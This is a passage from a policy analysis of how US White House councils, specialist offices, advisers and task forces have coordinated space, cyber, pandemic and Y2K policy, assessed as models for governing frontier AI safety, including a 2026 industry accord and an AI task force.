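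President Clinton let the National Space Council lapse in 1993 and gave its work to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Obama promised in 2008 to bring it back, then decided that the National Security Council and OSTP could do the job. Trump revived it on June 30, 2017, with Vice President Mike Pence as chair. He didn't need a new statute because the council had never been "formally disestablished", according to the White House's *Presidential Executive Order Reviving National Space Council*. Biden kept it under Vice President Kamala Harris.

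### A quick decision and a slow department

The revived council's work on satellite traffic shows that a council can settle a question but still depend on others to carry out the decision. The Pentagon had long tracked objects in orbit and warned satellite operators of possible collisions. On June 18, 2018, within a year of the council's revival, Trump signed a directive moving this service for civilian and commercial operators to the Commerce Department so the military could focus on its own needs.

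Commerce asked Congress for $10 million for 2020 to start the work. Congress gave Commerce's space office $2.3 million and ordered a study of whether Commerce was the right department for the job. The National Academy of Public Administration concluded in August 2020 that it was. The office received $10 million for 2021, $16 million for 2022 and $70 million for 2023. It opened the first version of its tracking system to a small group of operators on September 30, 2024, more than six years after the directive. The administration's budget request for 2026 proposed ending the programme.

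Some of the delay was reasonable, since the Pentagon's service kept running and a bad replacement could have led to collisions. But the council had no money to give Commerce and couldn't make Congress act faster. If an AI council moved model testing from one department to another, the first department would have to keep testing until the second had computers, staff and a budget.

The council had even less success when it needed a new law. Under a 1967 treaty, governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, but no US agency clearly regulates newer activities such as repairing satellites or mining the Moon. Congress asked the White House for a plan in 2015. The council under Biden sent one on November 15, 2023, less than an hour before a House committee was due to take up a Republican alternative. The committee approved its own version on a party-line vote, and neither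 became law. The law has a similar gap for frontier AI, and there is little reason to think a council would be more successful in filling it.

### The end of the council in December 2025

In May 2025 Politico reported that Trump would keep the National Space Council for his second term. Payload's *The Eternal Return of the National Space Council?* reported that companies wanted it back because they felt nobody in the White House cared about space as a whole. On December 18 Trump instead revoked the Biden order that set out the council's membership and duties. The White House's *Executive Order 14369* (2025) put the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in charge of coordinating Trump's new space policy.

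The order could not repeal the 1988 statute, so the council is dormant rather than abolished, much as it was between 1993 and 2017. A later president could revive it by signing a new order.

The early evidence on how OSTP has managed without the council is mixed. Guidance on nuclear power in space was due in mid-February 2026 and had not appeared a month later, according to ISS Tracker's *OSTP taking on space policy coordination work*. Kratsios had until mid-April to propose changes to the policy on rockets and launch sites, and the White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) came out on August 20. It replaced a 2013 version that the council had left in place under both Pence and Harris, though its release may look slow.

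The council's earlier decisions have lasted better than the council itself. Scott Pace, who ran its staff in Trump's first term, said the December order left most of that term's space policies unchanged, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Ensure U.S. Space Superiority*. The satellite directive also survived, but the order removed its promise of free basic warnings for operators.

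### Two councils for AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to advise on the country's response to the technology. Its final report, in March 2021, proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council. The vice president would chair it, and an assistant to the president would run it day to day. The commission thought no one in the White House brought together the security, economic and scientific sides of technology policy, so the council would write a national strategy and oversee the departments' work on it.

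Biden never created the council the commission proposed. In August 2022 he set up a narrower one for the new law subsidising chip factories, co-chaired by the national security adviser, the NEC director and the head of OSTP. It had a statute to carry out and billions of dollars to oversee, so departments had a reason to attend. The commission's proposal would have helped with coordination, but it was a poor template for AI safety, because a council meant to keep the United States ahead would find it hard to argue for holding back an American model.

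Biden created the White House AI Council in his October 30, 2023 executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired it. Its members included the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, who would both need invitations to an ordinary NSC meeting today. The council could call departments together, track their progress and settle differences between them, but it had no power over companies and no testers of its own.

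It had to track more than 100 tasks that the order set for over 50 federal bodies, according to Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*. The White House announced in January and April 2024 that agencies had completed every task due by then. That is a good record for a government that often misses deadlines, but the White House was assessing its own work, and it counted finished reports whether or not they were useful. Some of the credit also belongs to the order, which gave each task a deadline and a responsible agency.

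Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the council ended with it after less than 15 months. Some of the work survived because it was in the departments. The AI Safety Institute continued as CAISI. Agencies also kept the chief AI officers that Biden's order had required, because Trump's budget office kept the requirement in its April 2025 rules. The council's role in settling disputes did not survive, though the departments could have used it in their 2026 argument over testing.

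### How long the councils lasted

| Council | Years active | Legal basis | Chair | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Council | 2001–2009 with its own staff; since then with the NSC's | Executive order, 2001; statute, 2002 | The president, with the homeland security adviser running it | Obama merged the staffs; the council still exists in law |
| National Aeronautics and Space Council | 1958–1973 | Statute, 1958 | The president; the vice president from 1961 | Nixon abolished it in a reorganisation |
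| National Space Council | 1989–1993 | Statute, 1988; executive order, 1989 | Vice President Quayle | Clinton stopped using it |
| National Space Council, revived | 2017–2025 | The 1988 statute; executive orders, 2017 and 2021 | Vice Presidents Pence and Harris | Trump revoked the 2021 order; the statute remains |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | Never | None; a commission proposed it in 2021 | The vice president, under the proposal | No president created it |
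| White House AI Council | 2023–2025 | Executive order, 2023 | Bruce Reed, deputy chief of staff | Trump revoked the order |

Space councils operated for less than half of the 67 years between 1958 and 2025, although a statute authorised one for most of that time. Research on agencies finds that a statute helps them last, but these cases suggest that it helps councils less, because a president can stop calling meetings without abolishing the council. Six cases, one of them only a proposal, are too few to reliably estimate an AI council's odds of lasting, and they leave out the long-lived National Economic Council.

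### The arguments for a council

A council can give a subject people whose only job is to watch it. Ridge thought homeland security would be overlooked amid wars, and even Troy, who is wary of new councils, accepts that a separate staff can keep the president's attention on a threat. Space policy had its best moment in April 1961, when Kennedy wanted a response to the Soviets and a council already existed to write one. The Soviet flight, not the council, had caught his attention, so a council is perhaps most useful just after such a shock, when it can turn the president's interest into a plan before he moves on.

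A council also makes one office responsible for a subject spread across many agencies. Ridge counted more than 30 departments and agencies with homeland security duties, and a researcher quoted in The Space Review found up to 46 federal bodies with some role in space. The number for AI must be at least as large, since Biden's order gave tasks to over 50. If a water company called the White House about an AI attack, it would help if the staff knew which office should take the call.

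Supporters also want a senior official who can speak for the council's subject when others set budgets and priorities. Bhavya Lal, a former NASA official, hoped in 2025 that a new space council could persuade the budget office to spare NASA's research from deep cuts. An official for AI could argue for more testers at CAISI or object when another council planned to speed up a release. The Super Intelligence Force gives some officials this kind of role for now.

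In 1990, Congress also required the space council to take advice from industry through an advisory group, but the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether Quayle's council ever set one up. An AI council would need similar advice because developers know their models best, but they would have an obvious interest in its decisions. Including water utilities, hospitals and banks, which suffer if a model helps someone attack them, would provide some balance.

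### Troy's objections and some replies

Troy's main worry is overlap. He argues that beyond a certain number, councils hinder the decisions they should speed up. He quotes Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, who blamed "multiple owners and overlapping jurisdictions" for poor coordination and weak accountability. An AI council would overlap with the NSC on foreign hackers, with the NEC on investment and with OSTP on research.

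Those offices already overlap on AI, so the problem would exist even without a new council. A new council would help if the president transferred responsibility for AI to it from the other offices. Nixon made a similar transfer in 1970, when he created the Domestic Council and abolished three smaller councils on cities, rural affairs and the environment. If the NSC and NEC kept their own AI staffs, a new council would probably just add another party to each dispute.

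Troy also warns that new councils confuse people about who does what. Peter Navarro's trade office in Trump's first term was called the National Trade Council, but it had no real members to convene, and two journalists described it as essentially Navarro alone. A council can also be too large. Biden's Gender Policy Council had at least 36 members, and cabinet secretaries soon stop coming to meetings of that size.

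President Reagan's staff addressed the attendance problem by running seven small cabinet councils that met only in the White House and did not let members send substitutes. Troy cites the political scientist Shirley Anne Warshaw, who found that this system reduced fighting between departments compared with the three previous administrations. An AI council of eight or nine principals who had to attend in person would make decisions faster than one with two dozen members and their deputies.

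The hardest objection to answer is that a council may not last. A president will probably ignore a committee Congress forces on him, as The Space Review's *A new space council?* argued about an earlier proposal. If he sets one up himself, his successor may abolish it. Supporters can reply that a few years may be enough if the council spends them building something in a department. The White House AI Council lasted 15 months, but CAISI is still testing models. However, a council that expects to close soon can't promise a developer that the rules it negotiates will still apply after the next election.

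### The five tests

A council has as much access to the president as its chair does. Three of the four space and AI councils that operated were chaired by a vice president for some or all of their existence, and the results ranged from the Moon landing to years of inactivity. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the chair's interest and relationship with the president may matter more than the title. President Ford told Vice President Nelson Rockefeller that he could run the Domestic Council, but Rockefeller was more liberal than Ford's staff, and the arrangement helped push Rockefeller off the ticket in 1976. Reed was in a safer position as deputy chief of staff, because he already worked with the people who controlled the president's time.

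A council does not guarantee that a dissenting view reaches the president. In the water-plant case, the secretary of homeland security could lose the argument, and the chair's memo could recommend release without mentioning the objection. The order creating an AI council could copy the NSC's rule that one member's formal objection sends a case to the next level. The order would also need to set a time limit, because three weeks is not long for a case to pass through several levels.

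Whether a council has conflicting missions depends on the purpose the president writes for it. The HSC existed to protect people and had no industry to promote. The space councils had to promote exploration and business as well as coordinate safety, and the proposed technology council would have had competitiveness in its name. Even an AI council with a purely protective purpose would include the secretary of commerce, who wants the models sold, and the secretary of defense, who wants to use them. Both should be members, but neither should chair the council.

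Councils have little expertise unless they borrow it. Seven people could run space policy under Quayle because they could call in a panel like Augustine's, whose review took several months. An AI developer won't wait that long, so an AI council would leave testing to CAISI and the other laboratories but would need perhaps ten or fifteen people of its own who could read and question a test report. That is far fewer than Troy's figure for the HSC, but the council would have to compete for them with companies that pay much more.

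A council would have no more legal power over a developer than the NSC or the NEC has, and a statute that only created the council would not change that. But the council could decide in advance which test results would justify an export order from the secretary of commerce.

To make an AI council durable, Congress could follow the 1988 space law, which is only a few sentences long. A similar law could authorise the council and let each president choose its members. Presidents would be less likely to resist it than Reagan was to resist the more detailed bill. The council might still go years without meeting, but a president who faced an AI emergency could restart it in a day. The law wouldn't keep any experts employed in the meantime, so the testers would need permanent jobs in a department.

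## Using a specialist White House office

Congress can also give specialists a permanent office near the president, with its own budget. It has done so for science, cybersecurity and pandemics, among other subjects. All three offices still exist in law, but one had almost no staff in 2025.

### The science office that Nixon closed

OSTP's statute resulted from a quarrel between President Nixon and his scientists. Its predecessor, the Office of Science and Technology, was prominent in the early 1960s, when space and defence dominated national politics. It lost influence as attention turned to economic and social problems. According to a Ford-era paper in the Ford Library, it became a "special pleader" for scientists and often criticised the president it was supposed to advise. Richard Garwin, who led the panel that wrote a disputed report on the supersonic airliner, testified to Congress against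 the project while still advising the White House.

In July 1973 Nixon abolished the White House science office and the post of science adviser. The National Science Foundation took over the civilian work and the National Security Council took over the security work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020). President Ford chose to restore the office through Congress, and the law he signed on May 11, 1976 has kept OSTP open for 50 years.

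An AI office could anger a president in the same way, because its most valuable advice would sometimes be to delay a product he wanted to praise. Some later OSTP directors were more careful about whom they spoke for. In 1981 George Keyworth, President Reagan's director, told a scientific society that nothing required OSTP to represent scientists as a constituency.

### A say in budgets, but no control

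OSTP's director cannot give orders to a department or to the Office of Management and Budget. Each year OSTP and the budget office send departments a joint memo on research priorities, and OSTP advises departments while they draft their budgets. It helps review the drafts only after they reach the budget office, and the president, the budget director and the cabinet make the final choices. If Commerce requested too few testers for CAISI, OSTP could object at several points and still be overruled.

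Congress could let OSTP review research budgets earlier and move money between programmes. The Congressional Research Service warns that departments might respond by no longer labelling some programmes as research.

The Senate must confirm the director, but Congress can't guarantee access to the president. Some presidents also make the director an assistant to the president, a rank that usually brings better access. Clinton and Obama did this, but George W. Bush didn't. Michael Kratsios, the current director, holds both titles.

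OSTP also runs the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research across departments. The president chairs it and cabinet secretaries are members, but they rarely attend, so OSTP staff do the work with department officials. The council issued six formal reviews under Clinton, which gave him material for presidential directives, but it issued none between the end of his presidency and 2020.

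OSTP borrows much of its expertise. In February 2020, 43 of its 71 staff were fellows or on loan from elsewhere. It can also call on the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre funded by the National Science Foundation, which has about 40 full-time employees. The institute could analyse options for AI policy, but it would need secure computers and access to developers' models before it could check a safety test.

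### How a weak office gains influence

Dean Ball advised OSTP on AI for a few months in 2025. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he says OSTP has "no formal power" and is traditionally a "little brother" to the NSC, which usually has far more staff and more control over decisions. He also describes how he worked around these limits.

Ball asked former OSTP staff from every administration since Clinton's second term how they had coped. He visited departments in person and tried to be useful in meetings, where many officials knew little about AI. His job title mattered much less than he had expected. Who wrote the draft mattered more, because the drafter decides how to handle conflicting comments from departments. If a department still refused to cooperate, OSTP could ask the White House chief of staff to call.

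After the NSC cuts of May 2025, almost anything related to AI passed to Ball by default. The cuts raised OSTP's standing inside the White House but deprived it of a strong ally in disputes with cabinet secretaries. Ball had about 25 or 30 colleagues there when he left that summer. Former staff had told him that Biden's OSTP had about 150 people, but he believes the smaller office achieved more.

Ball was judging his own work, and this kind of influence tends to end when the person who built it leaves. He also admits that knowing how AI models work didn't help him much when he tried to influence the intelligence agencies, which he thought required someone with long-standing relationships there. He estimates that a chief of staff looks only about ten days ahead, so in the water-plant case, OSTP might struggle to get a call made until the release was less than two weeks away.

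### From an AI initiative to an action plan

OSTP has had a legal role in AI since January 2021, when a defence law created the National AI Initiative to coordinate federal research. The White House announced that month that OSTP had set up the office the law required. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, this office supports two committees, acts as a contact point, consults the public and helps agencies share what they learn. The law also requires a strategic plan that covers research on AI safety, but it gives the office no power over AI models.

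The law would be a poor basis for an AI safety office. It bars anyone working under the initiative from directing or interfering with an intelligence activity, so it would give the office no authority over classified tests at the National Security Agency. The initiative also expires at the start of 2031, ten years after it began.

OSTP had more influence through the AI Action Plan of July 2025. President Trump's January order for the plan, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, made the science adviser, the special adviser on AI and the national security adviser jointly responsible for it. In practice, OSTP led the writing, and Ball wrote most of the plan. It made more than 90 recommendations that departments could carry out with their existing powers and budgets. One was for CAISI to lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks.

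Ball sent each department only the recommendations that concerned it, because he feared that circulating the whole draft would lead to leaks and long arguments. He ran perhaps 20 to 40 of these small consultations in parallel. White House offices had the full text about a month before publication, but departments received it only at the last minute.

This was a sensible way to write a nonbinding plan, but it would be riskier for a decision about a dangerous model, because the drafter has to know in advance which departments have a stake. An official who didn't know that the Environmental Protection Agency works with water utilities might never ask it about the water-plant model.

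The plan was also meant to promote AI. Trump's January 2025 order set a goal of "global AI dominance", and later orders gave OSTP more promotional work. OSTP helps the Commerce Department choose packages of American AI technology to promote abroad. The science adviser leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and also had to help draft a proposed law that would override many state AI rules. An official with these duties would find it awkward to recommend that a leading American company delay its best product.

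By late 2026 OSTP had only a secondary role in decisions about dangerous models. Trump's June order requires the National Security Agency's director to consult the science adviser before deciding which models count as covered frontier models, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and Homeland Security's cyber agency design the classified tests and also need only consult the adviser, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

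The Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews of new models. Curi reported in October that these reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trump chose Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor to lead the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). None of the four works at OSTP.

Kratsios remained active on AI in other ways, attending a UN Security Council meeting on it in September. But he also set out views on how the government should fund science and oversee the money, in an October interview discussed in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026). After space policy was added in December 2025, he had a great deal to cover with a small staff.

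### The National Cyber Director

The 2021 defence law that created the AI initiative also created the National Cyber Director. John Bolton had abolished the job of White House cybersecurity coordinator in May 2018, the same month he dissolved the biodefence directorate. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber defence, proposed a Senate-confirmed director in March 2020. That September GAO reported that it was unclear which official was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy and suggested that Congress designate a leader in the White House.

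The director reviews departments' proposed cyber budgets and tells department heads whether the budgets fit the national strategy. This gives him a more specific role than OSTP has in AI spending, but he can't make a department change its request.

The office started slowly. The Senate confirmed Chris Inglis as the first director in June 2021, and Congress provided the first substantial funding, $21 million, in November, more than ten months after creating the post. By then Anne Neuberger was running cyber policy at the NSC. Broadly, her staff dealt with foreign hackers and current crises, while Inglis worked on defence at home and long-term strategy. However, the boundary was never very clear. If a foreign government used an AI model to attack American water plants, both offices could reasonably claim the lead.

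Senate confirmation gave the national cyber director standing with Congress, but it also caused long vacancies. Inglis left in February 2023, and the Senate didn't confirm his successor, Harry Coker, until December. Coker left in January 2025, and Sean Cairncross won confirmation that August. Between June 2021 and August 2025, the office lacked a confirmed director about a third of the time. Acting directors ran it during the gaps, but they usually have less influence with cabinet secretaries.

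The office's most important early product was the national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023. In February 2024, GAO found that the strategy and its implementation plan covered most of what a national strategy needs but lacked measures of results and estimates of cost. The office's staff said measures of results were not yet realistic. GAO replied that the government already collected figures on ransomware attacks and the money lost to them.

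GAO had found a similar problem in 2020, when the NSC staff were in charge and their plan identified no resources for 160 of its 191 tasks. Creating the new office made it clearer who was responsible, but Congress still didn't know what the work would cost. An AI office should probably have to publish cost estimates and a few measures of results, such as how many serious flaws developers fixed before release.

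### The pandemic office that lost its staff

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans. Its director would advise the president, coordinate the departments and have a seat on the NSC. President Biden opened the office in July 2023 and chose Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general, to lead it.

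After Trump's second term began in January 2025, the pandemic office lost nearly all its staff. Gerald Parker, who led work on biological threats at the NSC, left in July. Trump had told OSTP in May to write new rules for dangerous research on pathogens within 120 days, but OSTP missed the September deadline.

Congress had wanted to avoid a repeat of Bolton's 2018 decision on biodefence. The 2022 law stopped the president from formally abolishing the office, but he could still leave it almost unstaffed, with much the same effect on its work. The office's seat on the NSC was also of little use without a director.

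Congress could write a minimum staff into a law for an AI office, but a court would be reluctant to make a president hire advisers he didn't want. Lawmakers would probably do better to give the office a regular task that other officials depend on, such as OSTP's annual budget memo, which tells departments the research priorities before they ask for money. The pandemic office was also less than two years old when Trump took over, so it had little time to become useful to a president of either party. A later president could still restart that office without a new law, as Trump did with the space council in 2017.

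| Test | OSTP | National Cyber Director | Pandemic office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Good if the director is also an assistant to the president | Adviser by law, but the NSC's cyber staff may reach him first | A seat on the NSC, of little use without a director |
| Mission conflict | High. It promotes AI research and exports | Fairly low. Its main job is defence | Low. It has no industry to promote |
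| Expertise | Broad, with few staff for each subject | Strong on hacking, weak on biology | Strong on biology when it has staff |
| Legal powers | None over AI developers | None over AI developers | None over AI developers |
| Durability | A statute since 1976, but staff numbers vary widely | A statute since 2021. Presidents of both parties have filled the post | A statute since 2022, but almost no staff in 2025 |

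### Centralising AI strategy

A president could go further and centralise AI strategy in OSTP or in a White House steering committee. If OSTP were in charge, it would write one national strategy, including the plan for serious dangers, and departments would have to clear their AI plans with OSTP. If a committee were in charge, a few senior officials would be jointly responsible for the strategy. They might include the national security adviser, the NEC director, the science adviser, the budget director and the National Cyber Director. OSTP could supply the committee's staff.

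The best reason to centralise is that some decisions are too broad for any one department. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban the largest AI training runs and monitor large collections of AI chips. To judge this proposal, a president would need to know whether spies could find hidden chips, what the ban would cost American companies and whether the danger was serious enough to justify it. Intelligence officials could answer the first question and economists the second, but someone would have to combine the answers.

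OSTP could do that work, and its statute makes it more likely than a new committee to survive a change of president. But OSTP also promotes AI, and Ball's experience suggests it would lose a direct fight with a determined cabinet secretary. Giving it more staff wouldn't solve either problem. Ball warns that extra teams can spend their time arguing over who is in charge of a subject, though he also thinks OSTP needs more people to make sure departments carry out its plans.

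A steering committee would have more authority, because its members control budgets and access to the president. But they would be extremely busy and might soon send deputies instead. Unless Congress wrote the committee into law, it would be as easy to close as the White House AI Council was in January 2025. Ball doubts that the White House is a good place to develop new ideas, because staff there have so little time. This is a reason for outside experts and departments to do most of the thinking before a strategy reaches either body.

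The Genesis Mission offers a better model than full centralisation. The science adviser leads the mission overall and coordinates the departments, while the secretary of energy runs the computers and laboratories. The secretary must report progress to the president each year through the science adviser and the budget director. Under a similar order on AI safety, OSTP could set the questions for testers, and Commerce or Energy could run the tests. The order would need to provide a much faster route for urgent results than an annual report.

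### Which jobs the office could do

A specialist office would be most useful for setting rules for the government's own use of AI. OSTP has experience with this, because Trump's January 2025 order required the budget office to work with the science adviser on revising Biden's rules. The budget office would still have to issue the rules, since departments are used to obeying it.

The office could also prepare policy disputes for decision by explaining what a test result means and where experts disagree. It could chair the first meetings if the president told departments to attend. But it would need a rule on dissent like the NSC's to get unresolved disputes to the president. It would also be a poor neutral broker if its job included promoting AI.

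A specialist White House office could not run AI safety tests itself without laboratories and many more experts. The National Cyber Director proposed a separate evaluation centre in 2026. The specialist office could still choose which dangers to test for and ask an outside expert to check a surprising result.

The office could collect voluntary incident reports and look for patterns across companies, but it could not require developers to report. Companies might also hesitate to share secrets with it because OSTP is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, even though that law exempts trade secrets. A department with staff on duty at night would be a better first contact for reporting incidents.

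In a crisis, the office could quickly tell the president what a model can do and which fixes might work. The National Cyber Director could also help coordinate the defence of civilian networks. The departments would still have to issue any orders.

No existing specialist office can stop a company from releasing a model. But a president could more easily delegate such a power to the Senate-confirmed director of a specialist office than to an ordinary White House adviser. Trump delegated a much smaller power in July 2025, when he let the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) appoint officials to a group that coordinates export finance. Delegation would not help with export controls, because Congress gave that authority to the secretary of commerce. If Congress passed a licensing law that gave the power to the president, he could probably delegate it to OSTP's director.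 The director would then need lawyers, inspectors and an appeals process that the office has never had.

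## Appointing a single adviser or a temporary task force

A president can put someone in charge of AI within days by naming a single adviser or setting up a temporary task force. This requires no vote in Congress and usually no Senate confirmation, and companies and reporters immediately know whom to call. In October 2014, 17 days after doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States, President Obama named Ron Klain to coordinate the response. Klain, a lawyer and former chief of staff to two vice presidents, started within a week and left the following February.

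A single adviser usually has a few borrowed staff and no budget, can't issue orders to companies, and leaves no office behind. Task force members can use the legal powers of their regular jobs, but they still have to do those jobs as well.

### The Year 2000 council

The most successful example was the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which President Clinton created by executive order on February 4, 1998. Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so many computer systems would read 2000 as 1900. The council's chair, John Koskinen, who had recently left a senior post at the budget office, became an assistant to the president.

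More than 30 agencies sent members to the council, but its own staff was tiny. Departments repaired their own computers and told the budget office every quarter how many of their most important systems could handle the year 2000. About a third could in early 1998, 92% by Clinton's deadline of March 31, 1999, and more than 99% by December. Koskinen also set up about 25 working groups to get banks, power companies and other industries to share what they knew.

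Even this council needed help from Congress. In October 1998 lawmakers provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for repairs. They also passed a law giving companies some protection from lawsuits over honest statements about their readiness, because lawyers had been telling clients to keep quiet.

Few serious failures occurred on January 1, 2000, though a Pentagon system for processing spy satellite images went down for several hours. The council closed that spring. Critics pointed out that Italy and other countries that had started late also had few problems. Those countries probably depended less on old computers and could use repairs that others had already paid for, but the danger may also have been smaller than officials feared. The council is good evidence that one leader can get departments to finish a defined job on time, but weaker evidence that the job prevented a disaster.

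### How AI danger differs

Koskinen's Y2K work had a fixed deadline and a list of systems that auditors could check, while AI safety has neither. Developers keep releasing new models, so the work has no end date. A tester can show that a model helps someone attack a water plant, but can't show that it has no other dangerous abilities. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve.

The incentives also differ. Koskinen could rely on persuasion because almost every organisation shared his goal. A bank that repaired its computers in 1999, for example, was protecting itself. An AI developer that delays a model gives up sales mainly to protect other people, so an AI adviser would sometimes need to overrule a company.

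Some AI safety tasks resemble the Year 2000 problem. In the water-plant case, the release date sets a three-week deadline, testers can list the flaws, and utilities can count the plants they have fixed. A temporary coordinator with the president's backing could run the repair campaign well. But the next model might threaten hospitals, and someone would have to notice that threat before a new campaign could begin.

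### David Sacks as adviser

In December 2024 President-elect Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served as a special government employee, a legal category for people expected to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. This let him stay at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He and the firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, and the White House gave him waivers from the conflict-of-interest law for some of the investments he kept. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 449 investments with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict.

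The arrangement brought in someone who knew the industry and would probably not have taken a full-time government job. It also meant that the president's main adviser on AI could gain financially if the industry grew faster, since a waiver makes such an interest lawful without removing it.

Sacks had a great deal of influence for a part-time official. He shared responsibility for the AI Action Plan and supported ending a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump told Sacks and the science adviser to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws. These efforts all aimed to help American companies grow and never required Sacks to tell the president that a company should wait.

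He left the post in March 2026 after using up his 130 days. The action plan and the executive orders remained in force because departments were carrying them out. But he left no office, no testing staff and no procedure for deciding what to do about a dangerous model. When Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials that spring, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had to coordinate the response.

Sacks kept much of his influence. He stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, and gave the fullest public defence of the government's action against Anthropic in June. In October he joined the new task force. It is hard for Congress or anyone else to hold an adviser responsible for a policy when his influence depends so little on his job.

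### An accord with six companies

In September 2026 Trump said his administration would watch the AI industry "closely through the Department of Justice". About a week later, on September 29, he took a gentler approach and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Under the accord, the companies promised technical safety controls, an internal team to monitor their models, an external auditor and review by a committee of independent board members. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Trump has called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police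 themselves. The White House was considering whether to turn the promises into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, predicts this will lead to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

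Nguyen thinks that such a body could work but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He wants banks, hospitals, government laboratories and public-interest groups to join as a separate class of members. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could complain publicly or appeal to an official the task force would choose. He also suggests that an organization with testing experience, such as Sandia National Laboratories, help decide what to measure.

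The comparison with FINRA leaves out FINRA's legal backing. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI developer could leave an industry body if it disliked a ruling. Nguyen does expect the task force to consider whether the government needs new powers over such a body, and FINRA's example suggests that the government would need them.

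### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4, five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

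The vice president, the secretaries of defense and the treasury, and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). They are powerful enough to settle most disputes between departments if they attend.

Trump's post gave the group two aims, to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Nguyen describes its purpose similarly, saying the country should lead in finding new threats, especially from adversaries, while resisting both overregulation and regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict whenever a safety measure would slow an American company, and neither description specifies which then takes priority.

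At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and began a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027. By then it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

The leaders divided the work among themselves. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building the system developers will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Kupor and Cairncross have worked to protect the government's own computers from attacks that use AI.

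The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These closely match the three dangers that most worry safety experts, including loss of control over models, which no department has a long-standing duty to watch.

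The choice of experts is less reassuring. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, co-chair the panel. The first members Trump named in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a founder of Google. Both understand the technology, but their fortunes are tied to companies that signed the accord. An assessment by CAISI or a national laboratory would be easier to trust, and the task force could still ask for one.

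On December 3 the six companies met the task force and agreed on dates for their promises, which are set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
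| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The dates improve on the September text, because in January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. The Year 2000 council counted working systems, whereas a company could meet all of these deadlines by forming teams, writing plans and holding meetings, without fixing any dangerous flaws.

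The timing also makes the task force's report harder to write. The standards are due only 12 days before the report, and the auditors may have found nothing by then. The task force will probably have to judge self-regulation with little evidence of whether it works.

### Whether companies must report incidents

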